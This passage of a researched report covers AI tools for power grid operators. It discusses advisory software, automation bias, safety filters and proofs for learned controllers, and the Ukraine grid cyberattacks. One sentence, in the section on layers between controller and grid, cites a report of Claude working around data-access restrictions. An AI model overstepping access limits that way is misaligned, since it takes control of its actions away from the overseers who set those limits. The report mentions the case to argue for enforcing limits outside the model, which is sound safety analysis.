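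A simplified example shows why it needs many. Suppose the standard layout peaks at 98% of the limit with no switching, and a schedule with two switching actions peaks at 80%. Let the cost be

cost = w × peak loading + (1 − w) × number of switching actions

The schedule with switching scores better only if w is above about 0.92. If the program draws w uniformly between 0 and 1, it finds that schedule in roughly one draw in twelve. With several goals and thousands of layouts, a good compromise is even easier to miss.

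The program then picks 20 to 30 schedules that differ in which substations they use, and checks them with a full AC calculation in the simulator that operators already use. The operators see a table of the highest loading and the number of changes at each hour, and choose a schedule themselves.

In practice, this was too slow and produced too many unfamiliar layouts, which operators would have had to study before trusting them. TenneT therefore first deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist of schedules. The software checks them against the new forecast every day, and the developers revise the list with the operators about once a month. This gives up some of the possible improvement so that operators recognise the advice they receive.

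Viebahn and colleagues report that simple schedules often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. They also found a significant improvement over the strategies operators usually consider. These are the developers' own comparisons of calculated loadings, so they don't show how often operators took the advice or how the grid behaved afterwards. The first version of the tool uses search and optimisation, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

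A day-ahead tool has limited use in an emergency. The forecast had missed the overload that Koster followed, so no schedule based on that forecast could have been designed to prevent it. A list of familiar, tested layouts might still have given the operator somewhere to start.

Moving such tools closer to real time requires faster calculations. NESO, Britain's system operator, reviewed the available switching optimisers and found AC methods still too slow for use within the day and the interfaces too basic for control rooms. TenneT has since sped up its general grid studies with ReFlow, a platform that divides the calculations among many processors. LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy foundation, dates ReFlow's first production release to March 2026. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that performance improved at least tenfold. A similar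 gain would cut an hour-long search for layouts to six minutes.

### The French proposal and AI4REALNET

Researchers at the French transmission company RTE envisioned a broader assistant. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators explore remedies mostly by hand, using experience to decide what to try and a simulator to test it. Learning a different part of the grid can take an operator months.

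Their proposed assistant would replace dozens of screens with a single interface organised around tasks. It would show the operator which problem needs attention first, display only the relevant information, and recommend actions. The operator could question or redirect it, and it would adapt to the operator. It would also plan several hours ahead, because some actions, such as starting a power station, can take hours. The researchers call this "hypervision", as opposed to supervising everything at once.

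The proposal assigns fast pattern recognition to the software and slow reasoning to the person. That division looked natural in 2020, when the researchers described deep learning as a kind of artificial intuition. It fits less well with newer assistants that work through a problem in several steps. The researchers also argue for keeping a person in charge on grounds of coordination, responsibility and accountability, and that argument doesn't depend on how well the software reasons.

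AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, continues RTE's idea. AI4REALNET (2026) presents AINETUS, a platform that connects an operator interface to Grid2Op, the simulator used in the switching competitions. Learned agents propose actions, and the platform includes an alarm function. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the platform will also include fast power-flow solvers and estimates of uncertainty. LF Energy describes tools that let operators question the software's output and are meant to extend their judgement.

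AINETUS is a shared research platform, and because it is linked to Grid2Op, it inherits that simulator's simplifications. Before an operator could use it, a utility would have to connect the platform to its own grid model and show that the agents' actions are possible with the installed breakers.

### Assistants built on language models

A language model can make existing tools easier to use. An operator could ask in plain English what would happen if a line tripped, without knowing which program to open or how to set up the study.

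Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system with several software agents, each for a different task. One schedules power plants. Another takes a hurricane forecast, simulates damage to the grid and looks for ways the outages could spread. Language models interpret the user's request and coordinate the agents, but established programs do the calculations. The system checks numerical results before showing them to the user, because a language model might otherwise produce a plausible but false number.

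Argonne's researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They report that it consistently produced correct results and clear reasoning. The tests measured the software's accuracy, speed and reliability, but not whether operators would make better decisions with it.

An assistant can also calculate correctly but fail to answer the operator's question. Suppose an operator asks whether it is safe to open B–C in the five-line grid. The assistant runs one power-flow calculation, finds 75 MW on every remaining line, and answers yes. The flows are correct, but a contingency study would show that the next loss could black out the city. The assistant should therefore show which studies it ran and which losses they covered, and it needs a fixed rule to check N-1 security whenever an operator asks about safety.

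eGridGPT comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), another US government laboratory. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, combine a language model with specialised agents and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They also propose a display that changes with the operator's question, and using AI to match alarms with possible actions. They want rigorous testing and human oversight before anyone uses such tools in operation, and name invented answers, data privacy and cybersecurity among the risks.

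Language models may be most useful at first for control room paperwork. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that operators still write logs and reports by hand, which takes concentration without improving their understanding of the grid. A mistake in a draft report is also much easier to correct than a switching error.

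### What is in use and what is still a prototype

| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ReFlow | Runs TenneT's grid security studies | In production since March 2026 |
| GridOptions | Recommends substation layouts | In a TenneT control room; early in development in October 2025 |
| AINETUS | Combines learned agents with an operator interface | Open-source research platform |
| GridMind | Answers questions by running grid studies | Prototype tested on standard grid models |
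| eGridGPT | Combines a language model with a simulated grid | Research platform described in 2024 |

AI can also be used for automatic control without an advisory stage first, where the task is narrow. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, describes an AI tool that decides how much balancing energy the grid needs and activates the cheapest offers by itself, while operators keep an overview. A poor choice may waste money or leave a temporary imbalance, but a later activation can correct it, so this task is easier to hand over to AI than cutting off a district or splitting a substation.

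More advisory tools are being developed in the United States. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI, funds tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). GridMind supports one of the programme's main projects. Other grants concern planning, such as the scenario tool in ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects, but these cover many areas of science, so the total gives little indication of how much work concerns control rooms.

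Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a separate $14.2 million project with the Long Island Power Authority and others to manage the grid better with AI (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*). A utility's involvement is encouraging because many of the obstacles so far have concerned data, interfaces and working habits.

### Experiments with operators

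*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the more thorough tests of an advisory tool. The tool, ACAT, uses a neural network to recommend actions that would prevent the loss of a single component from pushing equipment beyond its limits. Participants work on a simulated grid, and the researchers measure the results in several ways.

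Speed is the time from the start of the problem until the operator has carried out a plan. Quality has two scores, one for how much the operator changed on the grid and one for how far equipment remained outside its limits. A questionnaire measures trust, including whether operators find the tool reliable and understandable. A chest strap records variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental workload rises.

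All of these measures are worth collecting because their results can conflict. An operator who accepts every recommendation may finish quickly and report high trust while leaving a line overloaded. But the study had only one pilot participant, so it can reveal a confusing screen or an impractical recommendation but not how much the tool helps operators in general.

A rough calculation shows how many people a larger study would need. If each operator works both with and without the tool, the number required for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is about

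n = (2.8 / d)²

where d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. For a medium-sized effect, d = 0.5, the study needs about 32 operators. With the eight that Koster observed, it could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large. Many control rooms don't have 32 operators to spare, so several utilities would probably have to run the same test.

AI4REALNET has prepared for studies of this kind with an evaluation plan that covers workload, trust and user experience. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks. CORDIS also lists a 2025 evaluation by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues of the user experience of a congestion tool. User experience matters for adoption, but whether operators like a tool may not reflect whether it improves their decisions.

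### When people trust the software too much

Larger experiments in other fields have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice even when better evidence is available. It can lead people to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to flag, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Both groups could see the events on their instruments, so the aid had made students less attentive to the instruments.

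Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 80% to 20%.

Grid operators have an advantage over these radiologists because they can test a recommendation by running a power-flow calculation. The calculation protects them only if it is independent of the advisory tool. If both use the same faulty breaker reading, the calculation will confirm the mistake.

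### The alarms that stopped in 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how an operator can rely on software by assuming that nothing is wrong when it raises no alarm. The account below follows the 2004 final report of the US–Canada task force that investigated the blackout.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The screens did not show the failure, and the operators went on assuming that no alarms meant no problems. The main server that ran the software failed at 2:41 and the backup at 2:54. Technical staff restarted them but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

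Three 345-kilovolt lines in the Cleveland area then sagged into trees and tripped at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated limits, so an operator watching for overloads might not have expected them to fail. Other utilities had phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms matching these reports. The operators recognised the alarm failure at around 3:42, almost an hour and a half after it began.

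By then they had little time left. Another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped on overload shortly before 4:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line tripped could have prevented the blackout. That would have been a drastic step for operators who hadn't known anything was wrong for most of the preceding hour.

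The same failure could affect a learned model, although none was involved in this case. An advisory tool that stops receiving data may keep displaying its last recommendation or calculate a new one from old measurements. An empty list of warnings should therefore show the time of the last successful check. A separate program can also send a test alarm every minute and alert the operators if it doesn't appear. NERC's standards have since required grid operators to monitor their alarm processors for failure.

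### Too many alarms and too little practice

Software can also hide a problem by reporting too much. Marot and colleagues (2022) write that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought a vast increase in alarms, and that operators are swamped with superfluous information. If a disturbance sets off 1,000 alarms, an operator who spends three seconds on each needs 50 minutes to read them all.

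A ranked list can reduce this to a few minutes by grouping alarms with a common cause. But if the software ranks the crucial alarm fortieth, an operator who reads only the top ten will miss it, much as the students missed events that their aid had not flagged. Operators should still be able to see the complete list, and some alarms, such as the loss of a major line, should always appear at the top whatever the model predicts.

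Loss of practice develops more slowly. In their 2020 proposal, Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI affects operations.

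Suppose an operator deals with 200 overloads a year, and an adviser handles 95% of them well enough that the operator needs to give them little thought. That leaves only ten to practise on, probably the most difficult ones. A new operator who starts with the adviser may never learn to solve the easy ones alone.

There is little direct evidence from control rooms on whether operators lose skill when they rely on advisory software, but medicine offers a comparison. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, it is a warning for control rooms, where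 the software may fail during the same emergency that calls for the operator's skill.

Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. A utility could run some simulator shifts without the advisory software and compare the results from year to year. When there is time, it could also ask operators to write down their own remedy before they see the software's.

### Is the operator's approval real?

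NERC addressed these questions in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operation, which combines advice on human factors with a survey of the industry. NERC holds that the operator "should have the final input". This fits current practice. At TenneT, as Koster observed, the operator always presses the button, even when software has suggested the action.

An approval given in a few seconds may be a formality. Suppose five in every 100 recommendations are wrong. An operator with five minutes and an independent simulation might catch four of them, but with ten seconds might catch only one. Automatic control would let through all five, so the hurried approval prevents one error per 100 recommendations while making the operator responsible for all 100.

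| How the recommendation takes effect | Wrong actions per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Approval after five minutes and a separate study | 1 |
| Approval after ten seconds | 4 |
| Automatic control | 5 |

The detection rates are assumptions, and operator review may be justified if it prevents a single error that would have blacked out a city. But review also causes delay, and in the earlier frequency example, ten seconds is far too long to wait. A rushed operator might also reject some good recommendations, which the table does not include.

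NERC's principle is therefore strongest for slow decisions, such as choosing tomorrow's substation layout or responding to the first overload, because the operator has time to find reasons to disagree. For faster decisions, engineers and operators give their useful input earlier, when they choose what the software may do and under which conditions.

Utilities could test whether operators' approval is an effective safeguard by recording how long operators take to decide, how often they reject a recommendation and whether they were right to reject it. In simulator training, utilities could also include some recommendations known to be bad. If operators approve most of these, their approval offers little protection against the tool's errors.

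Utilities may find it difficult at first to record what advisory software shows their operators. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that outputs they cannot audit are holding back wider use. According to one expert Wilden interviewed, few utilities could later trace which data the software had used, which actions it had taken and why. After a bad switching action, such a utility would know who had approved it, but not what the software had shown that person.

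## Keeping automatic controllers within safe limits

When software acts without waiting for a person, nobody can reject a bad action before it happens, so engineers have to build that check into the software and equipment between the controller and the grid. Most of the methods are conventional engineering, but nearly all the evidence on how well they keep learned controllers within safe limits comes from simulation.

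### Layers between the controller and the grid

The simplest layer is a restricted list of actions, such as the limit of one line per generation that Zhou and colleagues set for their agent, or a load-shedding list that leaves out a hospital's district. Such a list works without predicting what the grid will do. But it can't handle an action that is safe in the morning and dangerous in the evening, as opening a line often is.

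Before each action, a power-flow check calculates the resulting flows and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. A safety filter also replaces a blocked action with the nearest safe one.

Limiting the size and rate of a controller's actions caps the damage from an error, whatever its cause. The load-shedding controller that PNNL tested on a 39-bus grid can cut 20% of a bus's load every tenth of a second, so a faulty version could disconnect all of the bus's load in under half a second. A limit of 20% per second would stretch this to four seconds, giving a separate monitor time to switch the controller off, but it would also slow the controller when it is acting correctly.

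The last layer is a fallback to fixed relays when measurements arrive late or the software finds no safe action in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical equipment, recommends that a mechanism independent of the learned controller authorise each command, and only if the data behind it are recent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on access to data, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model for agents built on language models.

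### The filter as an optimisation

Let u₀ be the action that the controller proposes and u the action that the equipment carries out. The filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to

|Fₗ(u)| ≤ Fₗ,max for every line l

Vmin ≤ Vᵢ(u) ≤ Vmax for every bus i

fmin ≤ f(u) ≤ fmax

F, V and f are the line flows, voltages and frequency that a model of the grid predicts after action u. The expression ‖u − u₀‖ measures how much u differs from the proposed action, u₀. If u₀ already meets every limit, the difference is zero and the filter passes u₀ on unchanged.

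In the earlier three-line example, each line has a limit of 100 MW and carries 80 MW. If an agent proposes opening one, the model predicts 120 MW on each of the other two, so the filter rejects the proposal. The nearest safe action is to keep all three lines closed.

Once a fault has taken out one of the lines, doing nothing is no longer safe. If a load-shedding controller then proposes a cut of 20 MW, the filter raises it to 40 MW, the value of c that minimises (c − 20)² while keeping (240 − c)/2 at or below 100.

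Now suppose engineers have also limited each cut to 30 MW. If a separate device applies that limit after the filter has certified the 40 MW cut as safe, it reduces the cut to 30 MW and leaves each line at 105 MW. The limit should therefore be a constraint in the optimisation. The software then detects that no permitted action is safe and can raise an alarm.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) lets such a filter exceed a limit by an amount ξ, with a penalty of κ·ξ², so that it can still return an answer when it cannot meet every limit. In the example, the filter would cut the permitted 30 MW and report an excess of 5 MW per line. However, it may also accept a small, avoidable excess. With κ = 100 and no limit on the cut, it would cut 39.6 MW and leave each line 0.2 MW over its limit.

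Choosing how to measure the difference also involves a value judgement. Suppose engineers count a switching action as 1 and each megawatt of load shedding as 0.01. If the controller proposes opening a line, rejecting the proposal counts as a change of 1, while opening the line and cutting 40 MW of load counts as only 0.4. The filter would then disconnect customers to carry out a pointless switching action. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding the filter to add load shedding that the controller didn't request, unless a limit is already broken.

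Voltage and frequency keep changing after a command, so a filter for them has to consider speed as well. A control barrier function does this by allowing the grid to approach a limit only as fast as the remaining margin permits:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Here h is the margin and γ is a constant that engineers choose. If the limit is 49.0 Hz, the frequency is 49.4 Hz and γ is 0.5 per second, the frequency may fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second. In the earlier 25 GW system, losing 2 GW makes the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz per second, so the filter would immediately have to add generation or shed load totalling 1.2 GW. At 49.1 Hz, the permitted rate is only 0.05 Hz per second.

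Filters appeal to grid operators partly because they can be added to a controller whose inner workings are secret. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that operators may be unable to verify every new controller that manufacturers build into solar plants and batteries, and that manufacturers may not want to share the details. It reports that many operators, including some in the United States, Britain and Australia, are considering such safeguards.

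### How a wrong grid model defeats the filter

Suppose a fourth identical line normally serves the city but is out for maintenance, and the filter's model still shows it in service, with 60 MW on each of the four lines. When the agent proposes opening one of the working lines, the model predicts 80 MW on each of the other three, and the filter approves. In reality only two lines remain, and the 120 MW on each starts a cascade, even though the filter's calculation was correct for the model it used.

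Measurements could have revealed this error, because each line was carrying 80 MW when the model predicted 60. The software should therefore block switching whenever measured and predicted flows differ by more than a set amount. Some errors are harder to spot in advance. For example, the filter may disconnect a feeder with 40 MW of demand when rooftop solar panels supply 15 MW of it. This relieves the lines by only 25 MW and leaves the remaining two carrying 107.5 MW each.

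A model can also omit the limit that matters. At Granada in April 2025, the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was within the normal range when the relay on the other side tripped. A filter that checked only the 400 kV side would not have detected a problem.

Engineers can allow for errors in the model by adding a margin. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), researchers treat the model's error either as a disturbance with a known maximum or probabilistically. If flows in the three-line example may be up to 10% higher than predicted, the filter has to cut 58 MW instead of 40. Customers lose that extra 18 MW because the model is uncertain, and the guarantee still fails if flows are 11% higher than predicted. If engineers treat the error probabilistically, the limits hold only with the stated probability.

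### Penalties, constraints, filters and proofs

Researchers call a controller safe on quite different grounds.

| Method | What it does | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Subtracts points during training when the controller breaks a limit | Nothing about any particular action | |
| Constraint during training | Maximises the reward while keeping average violations below a threshold | At best, a low average over many runs | Training has succeeded, and the grid behaves like the simulator |
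| Runtime filter | Checks each action and replaces it if necessary | Every executed action meets the limits | The model and data are accurate enough, a safe action exists, and the calculation finishes in time |
| Mathematical proof | Calculates the worst output for a whole range of inputs | No output in that range breaks the limits by more than a proven amount | Inputs stay within the range, and the equations match the grid |

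Marchesini and colleagues built constraints into some of their switching tasks. One counts the time steps in which demand goes unserved or part of the grid becomes isolated, and another counts overloads and disconnected lines. The total over a run must stay below a threshold. However, an agent can meet the threshold on average over many runs even if one of them ends in a blackout. For example, an agent that breaks a limit for 20 steps in one run out of 100, and never in the others, averages 0.2 steps per run, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

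Training an agent with constraints doesn't reliably reduce violations either. *PowerZooJax* (2026) tests controllers for batteries, solar panels and flexible loads. Under normal conditions, every method had almost no voltage violations. Under unusually heavy load, ordinary learned agents broke the voltage limits in 0.23 steps per run, a simple fixed rule in 0.33, and an agent trained with a constraint in 0.83, barely better than the 0.93 with no control. This is one benchmark with small numbers, but it is a reason for engineers to test a "safe" agent against an ordinary one under stress.

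A filter can also keep the grid model within safe limits during training. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), agents with a safety layer had no voltage violations during training, while agents trained with only a penalty for violations needed about 500 practice runs to reduce them. But an agent that trains behind a filter may never learn to stay within the limits, because the filter corrects its mistakes. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) calls this projection dependence and proposes gradually reducing the filter's influence during training.

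A controller's safety record can reflect corrections to its actions as well as its own decisions. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports low violations during training but notes that the executed actions include human corrections, so the results do not establish that the learned controller is safe on its own. Utilities should therefore ask for both the violations recorded with the filter in place and how often the filter intervened.

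### What filters achieved in simulation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) gives both numbers for a switching agent on a 14-bus grid. Before each action, the software simulates one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the software blocks the action and does nothing for that step. The table shows averages from 20 runs with a forced line outage. Each run could last up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours of grid time.

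| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain agent with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the plain agent's survival, but average peak loading was still 114%, well above the 98% limit the check is supposed to enforce. This is probably because blocking a bad action doesn't relieve an overload caused by the outage itself. The two-level agent, which chooses from a list of preselected switching actions, did much better and rarely triggered the check.

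On a larger grid, the plain agent survived all 200 steps without any check. Its peak was 88%, compared with 87% for the full system, so this test is little help in judging the check. Malik calls the overhead negligible but gives no computing times, and describes the larger grid inconsistently, so the results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that a safe switching agent reduced voltage violations to below 0.5%, from 1.5% to 4.3% depending on the month. The baseline was no intervention, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the safety method rather than from ordinary control.

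Albustami and his co-authors describe a filter that wraps around conventional controllers rather than learned ones. It adjusts the settings of generators' voltage regulators and governors. On a four-generator system where voltage had to stay within 5% of normal, a rapid rise in demand pushed it about 9.5% away without the filter and 3.4% with it.

In a simulation of the 39-bus grid, every load rose by 15% in one second. The filter reduced the largest voltage deviation from about 16% to 8%. This was still outside the limit because the generators could not do more within their permitted range. When the loads rose by 20%, the grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter but survived with it.

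The filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. It took 7 milliseconds on average in the 15% case and 15 in the 20% case, but the slowest steps took 38 and 87 milliseconds. Solving the optimisation took under a millisecond on average, and most of the time went on calculating how each command would affect voltage a moment later. Preparing the formulas for that calculation is a one-off task, but it did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid, so the method is far from ready for a grid with thousands of buses.

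Albustami and colleagues also prove that their filter keeps the grid within its limits if the grid starts within them and the equipment has enough power to respond. They left two of the 39-bus grid's generator buses out of the voltage filter because their voltage was already too low at the start. A filter can prevent a controller from making things worse, but its guarantee doesn't cover a grid that is already outside its limits. This is a serious restriction for cascades, in which some limit is usually broken before the controller acts.

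### Proving limits on a neural network

Testing a neural network on thousands of cases can miss an input that produces a dangerous output. Verification instead calculates bounds on the output that hold for every input in a range. Suppose the output is the amount of load to shed, in MW, and equals 2·max(0, x − 100), where x is the flow on a line. If x can be anywhere from 90 to 120 MW, x − 100 lies between −10 and 20. Then max(0, x − 100) lies between 0 and 20, so the output lies between 0 and 40. This proves that the output never exceeds 40 MW for any flow in that range.

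On larger networks, the bounds become loose. If one part of a network calculates x and another subtracts the same x, the true result is always zero. A simple method that tracks each part separately uses only the fact that both values lie between 90 and 120, so it gives a range from −30 to 30. Splitting the input range into 90 to 105 and 105 to 120 narrows the result to between −15 and 15. More splitting tightens the bounds further but takes more time.

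In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) apply a more advanced form of this method to networks that predict the cheapest operating point for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They use fast bounds during training to penalise the worst possible violation, then search for tighter bounds afterwards. The table shows the results for a network that predicts every voltage on the 793-bus grid.

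| | Standard training | Training with a worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | 1% of normal voltage | 5% |
| Proven maximum voltage violation | 5,300% | 35% |
| Training time | 19.9 hours | 28.3 hours |

The bound of 53 times normal voltage shows only that the method could not get a useful answer for the standard network in the 300 seconds allowed. The new training made the bound about 150 times tighter, but the largest violation found in testing rose. The training therefore mainly improved what the researchers can prove, and the proof still allows voltages far above the 110% at which a typical overvoltage relay disconnects a plant. On the 57-bus grid, the method did better and proved that no line would be overloaded.

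These proofs assume that each load stays between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and that the grid's layout doesn't change. A line outage changes the layout, so the proofs would no longer hold just as an emergency begins. They also cover only a single moment, but a load-shedding controller makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Giraud and colleagues leave limits over several time steps to future work.

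Filters and proofs can support each other. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), which also reviews work on power systems, describes a layer that moves a neural network's output to the nearest acceptable point. Voltage violations of up to about 1% remained. The paper suggests using verification to find the inputs that cause the worst errors, so that a slower conventional calculation can handle them.

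### From recorded events to limited control

Even a controller with a filter and a proof has been shown to work only on a model, so engineers need to introduce it in stages. They can start by replaying past events, as PNNL's team did with recorded data from PacifiCorp's control system. Replay takes few resources and can't harm the grid. But a recording contains only what happened after the actions people took at the time, so once the controller selects a different action, engineers need a simulator to estimate what would happen next.

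Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real controller and its communication links, and sometimes real relays, to a simulator of the grid running in real time. These tests expose delays that ordinary simulations leave out. For example, they would reveal late commands from a filter that sometimes needs 87 milliseconds for a 20-millisecond step.

Next, the controller can run in parallel with the existing defences, receiving live measurements and recording commands that the equipment ignores. A year contains more than 100,000 five-minute intervals, nearly all uneventful, so engineers can measure how often the controller would act unnecessarily. But the trial provides little evidence about emergencies. If ten occur in two years and the controller gets all ten right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%. And because the grid never responds to the recorded commands, engineers can't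 see what the controller would have done after its first action.

Only limited control of real equipment can fill that gap. Sandia's damping controller for the western North American grid went through most of these stages. Its engineers tested it in simulations, then ran it on live measurements without sending its commands. In 2016 they began letting it adjust the power on the direct-current link between Oregon and Los Angeles, and compared how the grid's oscillations died away with the controller on and off. They limited the adjustments to 125 MW in either direction, about 4% of the link's capacity, and a separate supervisory program could switch the controller off if its data or behaviour looked wrong.

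That controller follows a fixed formula, which makes its behaviour easier to predict than a neural network's. Engineers could introduce a learned controller in the same stages, starting with small, reversible actions. They would have to repeat the earlier stages after each retraining, because a retrained network can behave differently in situations that the old one handled well.

### Controllers that work against each other

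Controllers that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose the city's fourth line is back in service and all four lines carry 60 MW each. Two agents, each responsible for part of the grid, propose opening a different line at the same time. Each filter predicts 80 MW on the remaining three lines and approves. With both lines open, the other two carry 120 MW each.

Dividing the spare capacity between the agents would not prevent them from overloading the lines together. Each line has 40 MW to spare, so each agent could be allowed to use 20 MW. Opening one line adds 20 MW to each of the others, so each agent's proposal to open a line would pass. But opening two lines adds 60 MW to each remaining line, because the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. It is safer to let only one agent switch at a time and make the next one wait for new measurements. This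 works for overloads that develop over minutes, but someone has to decide which agent keeps control if the communication link between them fails.

A frequency cascade moves too fast for a learned controller and the fallback relays to act in turn, so together they can disconnect too much load. Suppose a 25 GW system loses 2 GW of generation and frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second. At 49.2 Hz, the controller orders a 2 GW load cut, but the command takes 0.8 seconds to arrive. After 0.4 seconds, frequency reaches 49.0 Hz and the relays disconnect 1.875 GW of load, nearly enough to offset the lost generation. The controller's command then cuts another 2 GW, leaving a generation surplus of almost 1.9 GW, and frequency rises about as fast as it had been falling.

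The device at each substation can check frequency again just before it disconnects customers, and ignore the command if frequency has stopped falling. This helps avoid disconnecting more customers than necessary. Fixed relays avoid much of this problem because each stage waits for a lower frequency, so later stages act only if earlier ones were not enough. They can still interfere with other equipment, as they did in Spain and Portugal, where shedding load raised a voltage that was already too high.

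Training the controllers together in one simulator would let each learn how the others respond. But the grid has many owners, and one company's software update can change the conditions for everyone else's controllers. Companies would have to repeat joint tests after every significant update, which is difficult if they keep their software secret.

Local safety filters can also conflict with the needs of the wider grid. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* notes that researchers do not yet understand how far these filters might prevent batteries and solar plants from supporting frequency. A filter might limit a battery's output to keep the local voltage within limits while the grid is short of power. If thousands of batteries did this at once, each would stay within its limits while frequency fell towards the first stage of load shedding.

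## Attacks on the grid and on its AI

An attacker may be able to feed a safety filter false measurements, which can lead it to approve a dangerous action. An attacker can also choose which lines to disable, while a storm brings down lines regardless of the effect on the grid. Suppose that losing any one of 100 pairs of lines, out of the 184,528 possible pairs on the Bonneville network, would black out a city. A random pair would do so about once in 1,800 cases, but an attacker who has studied the network can pick one of the 100. Attackers can also wait for the coldest week of the winter and change their methods when a defence works.

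Evidence from real grids comes mainly from two attacks in Ukraine and one in Poland. None of them is known to have set off a cascading failure or involved a learned grid controller. Researchers know about false measurements and misled models from mathematics and simulation.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, all within half an hour, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, is based on interviews with staff. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and a security training institute, also draws on technical evidence. It concludes that the attackers had probably been inside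 the companies' networks for more than six months.

The attackers took over the operators' workstations and used the control software much as the operators would have, and the companies' automation carried out the commands. Protection relays did not counter the attack, because they respond to abnormal measurements and don't reclose a breaker that someone has ordered open. The attackers also disabled communication devices at the substations, so that operators could not reclose the breakers from the control room. E-ISAC and SANS consider the three companies especially attractive targets because the companies could open breakers remotely at many substations.

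Staff restored supply in six hours by operating the equipment manually, according to Lee and Conway's *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, credit operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand. The companies then had to work without their automation for almost a year.

The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The city lost power equal to about a fifth of its consumption, according to *Industroyer*, a summary by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE. This time a program opened the breakers without anyone directing it. Lee and Conway say it did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. The program followed instructions written in advance, so this speed didn't require machine learning.

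Manual operation again restored power. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* quotes the head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, as saying that engineers began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter.

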